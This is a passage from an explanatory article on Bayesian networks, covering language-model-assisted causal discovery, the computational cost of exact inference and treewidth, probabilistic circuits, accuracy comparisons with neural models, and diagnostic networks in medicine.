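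Memorisation makes the language model look better than it would be on a new problem. Srivastava and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.93 for a language model on ASIA and 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph, which has a similar number of variables. They also tried a combination in which PC may not remove any arrow that the language model proposed. These are the scores on the four newer graphs, in a test where most of the data came from simulations:

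| Graph | PC alone | Language model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the lungs | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Bus delays in Sweden | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Complications of COVID-19 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The combination won every time, but none of the methods were of any use on the last graph, which has 63 variables.

Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, show why the two sources complement each other. They ran three structure-learning algorithms and three small language models on 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables. The algorithms had 10,000 simulated records per network. To make the networks harder to recognise, they renamed the variables, for example using "endemic_travel" for the variable recording a visit to Asia.

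| | Algorithms using data | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| True links found | 80% | 60% |
| Found links with the right direction | 77% | 96% |

Averaging the results of the algorithms and the language models gave a better graph than either alone in 22 of the 26 networks. Of the algorithms' false arrows, 60% had the wrong direction, compared with only 7% of the language models'. Another 31% of the language models' false arrows skipped an intermediate variable, and 30% joined two effects of a common cause. For example, a language model might draw an arrow from smoking straight to the X-ray result, although the two are related only indirectly.

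The disguise was imperfect because another language model wrote the new names and descriptions after seeing the true network. Kitson and Constantinou checked whether the more recognisable networks gained more from the combination and found no such pattern, but they still consider the question open.

The 96% is also limited in a more basic way, because it measures agreement with experts. The reference graphs came from experts and published research, and so did much of what the language models learned. If the experts share a mistake, a model that repeats it will be scored as correct. This matters little to a hospital that wants a reasonable graph of a well-understood disease, but it is a serious problem for a scientist who hopes to discover something, since the most interesting arrows are those that nobody has written about.

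*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about training, standard methods can't teach a language model to distinguish a true graph from a similar but wrong one. It proposes a narrower role, in which the language model only answers questions about what an intervention would do, and a separate calculation uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each graph. The answers still have to be right, and for an effect nobody has studied, that requires an experiment.

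### What can be extracted reliably

Learned graphs have been most useful for deciding which experiments to do. Glymour and colleagues describe a search for genes that affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers. The researchers had measurements of 21,326 genes but only 47 plant samples, far too few to learn the whole graph. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data. For each half, they estimated the smallest effect each gene could have on flowering across all the graphs in the equivalence class. They ranked the genes by how often this estimate was among the largest.

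Five of the top 25 genes were already known to affect flowering. The researchers could test nine of the others with viable mutant plants, and four of those affected flowering too. They did not compare these with randomly chosen genes, but four out of nine is a very good result for a list drawn from over 21,000. The method worked without relying on any particular graph being correct, because it used only conclusions that held up across many graphs and samples.

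The same caution can be applied to other claims that people might read from a learned graph:

| Claim | How far to trust it |
|---|---|
| Two variables are strongly related | Usually reliable, given enough records |
| A variable is relevant to an outcome | Good enough for a shortlist of experiments |
| A causes B and not the reverse | Reliable after a suitable intervention; otherwise it depends on colliders, noise or outside knowledge |
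| A affects B directly | Weak, because an unrecorded variable may lie between them |
| There is no arrow between A and B | Weak in small datasets, and wrong if two effects cancel |
| The whole graph is correct | Not credible for dozens of variables without experiments |

The least reliable claims in a learned graph are among its most informative. For example, an arrow may be missing from a network learned from hospital records only because there were 1,000 patients instead of 10,000. A program could help by reporting how often each arrow appears when it repeats the analysis on different samples, and which arrows can be reversed without changing the fit. Even an arrow that appears every time can be false if an unrecorded factor affects both variables, as hot weather affects both ice cream sales and drownings.

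## What explicit structure costs in accuracy and computation

A graph with all its arrows right may still be of little use, because a computer could need years to answer a question with it. It may also predict less accurately than an opaque model trained on the same data. Computing time depends mostly on the shape of the graph, while the loss of accuracy depends more on whether the data are named measurements, such as age and blood pressure, or text, images and sound.

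### Why inference can be slow

Variable elimination took six short steps in the lung cancer network, but no known method is fast for every network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains the main idea in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, which is that a network can represent a logical formula. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" becomes a network in which A, B and C are fair coin tosses, each bracket has its own variable, and a final variable represents the whole formula. The probability tables for the brackets and the whole formula contain only zeros and ones. Four of the eight combinations of A, B and C satisfy the formula, so the final variable is true with probability 0.5. If no combination satisfied it, the probability would be 0. Software that could always calculate such probabilities quickly could also quickly determine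 whether any formula of this kind can be satisfied, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

An approximate answer is often good enough for a doctor, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing one is NP-hard too. So we shouldn't expect any method to get within, say, ten percentage points of the right answer in a reasonable time for every network.

Huggins also describes a more hopeful result by Dagum and Luby, a randomised method that is fast as long as the tables contain no extreme contrasts. The test divides the highest probability of each value in a table by the lowest. In the lung cancer network the largest ratio is 50, because cancer rates range from 0.1% to 5%. In ASIA, the table for "Tuberculosis or cancer" contains zeros, so the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply. This doesn't matter in a network as small as ASIA, but it might in a large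 one. The limitation is also awkward for the view that graphical models join logic and statistics, since strict logical rules make the worst cases so hard.

### Treewidth

Most real networks are not worst cases. What usually decides whether exact inference is feasible is the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, define it in a way that amounts to the following steps:

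1. Draw a line between any two parents of the same variable, and replace all the arrows with plain lines.
2. Add lines until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Find the largest group of variables that all have lines to each other, and subtract one from its size.
4. Repeat with other choices of shortcuts. The smallest result is the treewidth.

In the lung cancer network, the first step joins Pollution and Smoker, which then form a triangle with Cancer. This triangle is the largest group, so the treewidth is 2. The ASIA network has three more variables, but its treewidth is also 2.

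The largest table that exact inference needs covers one more variable than the treewidth. For variables with two values, the sizes are:

| Graph | Variables | Treewidth | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 400 | 1 | 4 |
| Single loop | 400 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 by 20 grid | 400 | 20 | 2.1 million |
| 40 by 40 grid | 1,600 | 40 | 2.2 trillion |

A grid requires a lot of computation because many connections link its two halves. Suppose a program works through the 20 by 20 grid from left to right. At any point it needs a number for every combination of values of the variables on the boundary between the finished part and the rest. The boundary has 20 binary variables, so there are about a million combinations, and adding the next variable doubles that.

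In *Bound Propagation* (2011; first published in 2003), the exact method failed on grids larger than about 25 by 25. Computers have far more memory now, but each extra row and column doubles the table the method has to store, so a thousand times the memory allows a grid only ten rows and columns larger. The paper's approximate method took 71 minutes to find upper and lower limits for all 1,600 probabilities in a 40 by 40 grid.

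Each variable in a grid has at most four neighbours, so a person could check each part as easily as in the lung cancer network without suspecting that exact inference might be difficult. The number of variables is also a poor guide to this difficulty. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) recommends checking the treewidth before giving up on an exact answer.

Kwisthout and colleagues proved that low treewidth is necessary as well as sufficient for efficient exact inference, in the sense that no method can be efficient for arbitrary networks of high treewidth under a standard assumption in computer science. Inference can still be efficient in special cases. *Efficient Exact Inference in Planar Ising Models* (2008) covers certain two-valued models whose graphs can be drawn without crossing lines.

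Engineers usually keep treewidth low by giving each variable few parents, which can make the model less accurate. *Assessing Serious Spinal Pathology Using Bayesian Network Decision Support*, a study of a network built with clinicians, warns that limiting the number of variables and arrows risks leaving out things a clinician would normally consider.

### A network that would have needed 50 years

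QMR-DT, a medical network from 1991, has about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. All its arrows run from diseases to findings. A finding with ten possible causes would normally need a table with 1,024 rows, but QMR-DT uses a shortcut called a noisy-OR, in which each disease has an independent chance of producing the finding. Suppose flu causes a cough in 60% of patients and bronchitis in 50%, and 5% of people cough for other reasons. Someone with both diseases has no cough only if none of the three causes produces one, and the probability of that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.19, so 81% of such patients cough. A finding with ten possible causes then needs only 11 numbers, and a doctor can make sense of each one.

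But a network that is easy to read may be very slow to run. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan 2011, first published in 1999) examined a standard set of difficult cases. The median size of the largest fully connected group was 151.5 variables, which would require a table with about 4 × 10⁴⁵ entries. Heckerman had designed a faster exact method for this network, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of positive findings. It could handle about 20, and the median case had 36. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated that it would need an average of 50 years per case on the computers of the time. A computer a million times faster would take about 26 minutes, but if each extra finding doubles the work, 20 more positive findings would raise the time to 50 years again.

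Negative findings are easier to process because the absence of a cough counts against flu and bronchitis separately, so software can update the probability of each disease by itself. When a cough is present, evidence for one disease makes the other less likely, so the software has to consider them together. This effect, called explaining away, is one of the main attractions of Bayesian networks, but it also accounts for most of the computation here.

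Jaakkola and Jordan's method replaces the exact formula for some of the positive findings with a simpler one that treats the diseases separately, and adjusts it to match the exact formula as closely as possible. They stress that the two hardness results don't make exact and approximate inference equally hard in practice. Engineers often get good approximate answers about the flow of fluids when they can't find an exact solution. But a doctor who doubts an approximate answer from QMR-DT can read every number in the network and still be unable to check the answer by exact inference, at least in the hard cases.

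### Probabilistic circuits

Another option is to build a model in which inference is always quick. Vergari (2024), in a lecture called *What's the difference between PGMs & Neural Networks?*, presents probabilistic circuits as a middle ground. A circuit is a calculation made up of simple distributions, weighted sums and products. The part of the lung cancer network that links cancer to its two effects becomes

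0.01163 × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(Dyspnoea | cancer) + 0.98837 × P(X-ray | no cancer) × P(Dyspnoea | no cancer)

The probability of a positive X-ray and dyspnoea together is 0.01163 × 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.98837 × 0.20 × 0.30, or about 6.6%. If it isn't known whether the patient has dyspnoea, the program replaces both dyspnoea terms with 1, which gives 20.8%, the overall probability of a positive X-ray.

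This trick works when a circuit meets two conditions. The branches of every sum must cover the same variables, and the branches of every product must have no variables in common. Ignoring any set of variables then takes a single pass through the circuit, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Finding the most probable explanation this way requires a further condition. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows that this problem is NP-hard in general for Bayesian networks.

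Software can compile a Bayesian network of named, discrete variables into a circuit. The hardness results still apply, because the circuit may be enormous. But it can be much smaller than the treewidth suggests if some variables matter only in certain circumstances. For example, the dose of a drug makes no difference to patients who don't take it, so a circuit can leave the dose out of their branch.

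Whether a circuit is readable depends on where it came from. Vergari points out that a node in a graphical model is a variable, while a node in a circuit, as in a neural network, is a step in a calculation. If a hospital compiles the lung cancer network into a circuit, its doctors can still read the original graph while the computer uses the circuit. But programs can also learn circuits directly from data, with up to billions of parameters. One can interpret each sum in such a circuit as a choice between the values of a latent variable, but nobody has named those variables, and they may be no more meaningful than "smoker's lung". A doctor could use such a circuit to get exact answers about any measured variable and still be unable to read it.

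### Accuracy on named measurements

Rudin argues that when the data are structured and the variables are meaningful, complicated models usually predict little better than readable ones. The claim is about readable models in general, of which Bayesian networks are only one type.

In 1997, Nir Friedman, Dan Geiger and Moises Goldszmidt tested several Bayesian networks as classifiers on 25 datasets. When a program was free to learn any graph, the result was sometimes less accurate than naive Bayes, which assumes that the inputs are independent once the outcome is known. The program looked for a graph that described all the variables well. With 30 inputs, the predicted outcome is only one of 31 variables and may count for little in the score. A more restricted network, in which each input could depend on the outcome and one other input, did better and was competitive with a leading decision tree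 program of the time.

Microsoft Research ran a more recent and much larger comparison on US births, testing logistic regression, a Bayesian network, Neural Graphical Models (which use a neural network for the functions in a graph) and explainable boosting machines. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input, which people can inspect, and adds up the results. The survival score below is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen infant who died than to one who survived.

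| Model | Average error in length of pregnancy (weeks) | Survival score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.51 | 0.633 |
| Bayesian network | 1.04 | 0.655 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1.31 | 0.680 |
| Neural Graphical Model, no restrictions from a graph | 1.56 | 0.721 |
| Neural Graphical Model, Bayesian network's graph | 1.36 | 0.752 |

The Bayesian network had the smallest average error in predicting the length of pregnancy, although Microsoft Research's summary describes its new models as more accurate than Bayesian networks. The new models did predict survival more accurately. The Bayesian network also made more large errors on the length of pregnancy, so it did worse than the boosting machine on a measure that penalises such errors heavily.

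The last two rows are the most informative. The neural model did better when it was limited to the graph's connections than when it could use every connection, so the graph doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy. The Bayesian network used the same graph but scored much lower on survival, probably because it relied on tables and because continuous measurements such as birth weight had to be sorted into categories, since the software couldn't handle a mix of the two. If so, a hospital could keep a readable graph with little loss of accuracy, but it would have to give up the readable tables.

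Microsoft Research also says that its models "particularly shine" at predicting rare causes of death. They scored 0.497 for precision and 0.500 for recall, averaged over the possible answers, while the other models scored below 0.23. But a program that always answered "alive" could get the same scores. Because 99.48% of the infants survived, it would have a precision of 0.9948 and a recall of 1 for that answer, and zero for any other, which gives 0.497 and 0.500 when averaged over two answers. There were 12 possible answers, so most likely the models never predicted a death and the averages left out most of the causes.

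Other work on pregnancy supports Rudin more directly. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) compared explainable boosting machines with random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on four complications, including stillbirth and early pre-eclampsia. The explainable boosting machines were at least as accurate as the others on outside data, and their probabilities were better calibrated. Each one is readable, but it predicts only one outcome and has no graph of how the inputs affect each other, so these results are not evidence that a Bayesian network would have done as well.

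TabPFN, a neural network that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2025, may be the hardest model for any readable model of tabular data to match. They trained it on over 100 million artificial tables, many of them generated from random causal graphs. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known answers to predict the rest in one pass, without further training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for hours. The comparison didn't include Bayesian networks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing one. TabPFN does make Rudin's claim harder to defend for small datasets, where readable models used to have an advantage because opaque learners had too little data to learn from. Although many of its training tables came from explicit graphs, TabPFN doesn't give users a graph of their own data.

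### Predicting missing links

Graphical models can do better than neural networks when the inputs are poor. *How do probabilistic graphical models and graph neural networks look at network data?* (Lapenna and De Bacco, 2026) compared the two on predicting missing links, such as citations between papers or emails between colleagues. The graphical models were stochastic block models, which assign each node to one or more hidden groups and estimate how likely links are within and between groups. For example, such a model might estimate a 10% chance that two people in the same department exchange emails, and a 1% chance if they are in different departments.

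With detailed, reliable information about each node, and links mostly between similar nodes, graphical models and graph neural networks were about equally accurate on average. The graph neural networks were usually more accurate on individual splits of the real data. The graphical models did better when the information was sparse or noisy, and when links mostly joined dissimilar nodes. This makes sense because a block model can work from the links alone, while a graph neural network needs some description of each node. In the 2025 version of the study by Lapenna and De Bacco, the neural networks generally did about as well with a list of each node's known links as with real information about the node. The list helped mainly on a dataset with only nine facts per node and on some networks that mostly joined dissimilar nodes. The study's artificial networks came from the same kind of process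 that block models assume, which favoured the graphical models, so the ten real datasets are the fairer test. Both types needed similar computing resources.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the hidden groups were real. Lapenna and De Bacco compared models on a network of scientific papers, and all of them scored between 0.89 and 0.93. But one graphical model found many small groups, another found seven, and the neural network's output suggested one dominant group with a few smaller ones. Someone who read the groups as research fields would divide the papers differently depending on the model, and the scores give almost no reason to prefer one division.

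### Text, images and sound

Rudin's claim about structured data is little help with photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A graph over the pixels would also be impractical. Even for a black-and-white picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a graph that connects only neighbouring pixels has a treewidth of 1,000, so the largest table in exact inference would have more than 10^301 entries.

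Words come in sequence, so text and speech can be modeled as a chain, which has a treewidth of only 1. A hidden Markov model is a graphical model that does this, with a latent state at each step that produces a word and determines the probabilities of the next state. That one state has to hold all the information the model carries forward. Tracking 30 independent yes-or-no facts from earlier in a letter, such as whether the patient smokes, takes 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and the transition table has over 10¹⁸ entries. Splitting the state into 30 variables makes the tables small again but raises the treewidth. A large language model keeps far more of the letter available at every step.

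Probabilistic circuits have narrowed this gap. Vergari reports that they can compete with variational autoencoders and another family of neural generative models at modelling complicated data. But those circuits are large and learned, so people can't read them. On text, images and sound, a readable graphical model can't do most of the tasks at all unless a neural network first turns the data into named variables.

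### Diagnosis by network, doctor and language model

Bayesian networks have been tested longest in medicine. Pathfinder, which Heckerman and colleagues developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, helped pathologists distinguish more than 60 diseases of the lymph nodes. An early version used naive Bayes. A later version represented the dependencies between findings, and its diagnoses were more accurate, which justified the work of adding structure in this case.

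Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, compared a much broader network with 44 doctors on 1,671 written cases. The network covers hundreds of diseases, symptoms and risk factors, and doctors and epidemiologists supplied its probabilities. Each doctor listed possible diseases for some of the cases, and the network produced a list of the same length. An answer counted as correct if the true disease was on the list.

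Richens and colleagues ranked each disease by the number of symptoms one would expect to disappear if a doctor cured it. They argue that this is better than the usual ranking by probability, because a patient can have a disease that isn't causing the symptoms. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, but angina is a better explanation. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of emphysema, and curing it would remove 0.1 symptoms on average. Angina has a 30% chance, and curing it would remove two. Emphysema scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and angina scores 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so angina ranks higher.

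| Who made the list | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.4% |
| Network, ranked by probability | 72.5% |
| Network, ranked by symptoms removed | 77.2% |

A closely related ranking, by the number of symptoms expected to remain if every other cause were removed, scored 77.3%. It placed the true disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7% of cases and lower in only 1.9%, and it helped most with rare diseases. It required no changes to the network and no more data. An ordinary classifier couldn't have been improved this way, because it doesn't represent which diseases cause which symptoms. Explicit structure increased accuracy here, although the method depends on the noisy-OR assumption as well as on the arrows. Doctors wrote the cases, which did not involve real patients. The network used only findings recorded in a suitable form, while the doctors diagnosing the cases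 could also read the case notes, which gave them an advantage. The research came largely from Babylon Health, a company that developed diagnostic software.

Language models can work directly from the notes, suggest a disease that nobody listed in advance and ask for further tests. In a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, a system built around OpenAI's o3 model correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases. Experienced doctors, working without colleagues or search engines, diagnosed about 20%. These percentages can't be compared with those in the 2020 study, because the cases were much harder. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than o3. A hand-built network would now be unlikely to match a language model on a broad range of complaints described in ordinary language.

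*Critique of impure reason*, a 2025 review of medical language models, calls their ability to reason about causes a matter of debate. It cites GPT-4's success at working out the direction of cause and effect in neuropathic pain, but the model may have remembered one of the published causal graphs of that condition. A language model can also give a fluent explanation of its diagnosis that doesn't reflect how it reached that diagnosis. In Richens and colleagues' network, by contrast, a doctor can look up the number that links angina to chest pain.

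### Why few clinics use them

The main obstacle to using Bayesian networks in hospitals seems to be the complexity of medical data rather than the networks' accuracy. *Recent Advances in Systems and Network Medicine*, a conference report published in 2020, gives this complexity as the reason that networks that include decisions are underused in medicine, although they are regularly used in business.

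Much of the problem is filling in the probability tables. *Dynamic Bayesian networks for prediction of health status and treatment effect*, a 2022 paper about a network for chronic leukaemia, reports that the detailed clinical data didn't exist, so an expert had to estimate many of the probabilities. Building the network also took so long that it left out newer drugs already recommended as first treatments in the latest guidelines. A doctor could see from the list of treatments that these drugs were missing, but adding them would still require their probabilities.

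Other obstacles would affect any diagnostic program. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls for prospective studies to find out whether using a network helps patients. Hospitals also have to agree on the probability of sepsis at which staff should act, and keep the program from producing too many alerts. A readable network may make that discussion easier, but hospitals would still have to decide how many patients to treat unnecessarily in order to catch one more case of sepsis.
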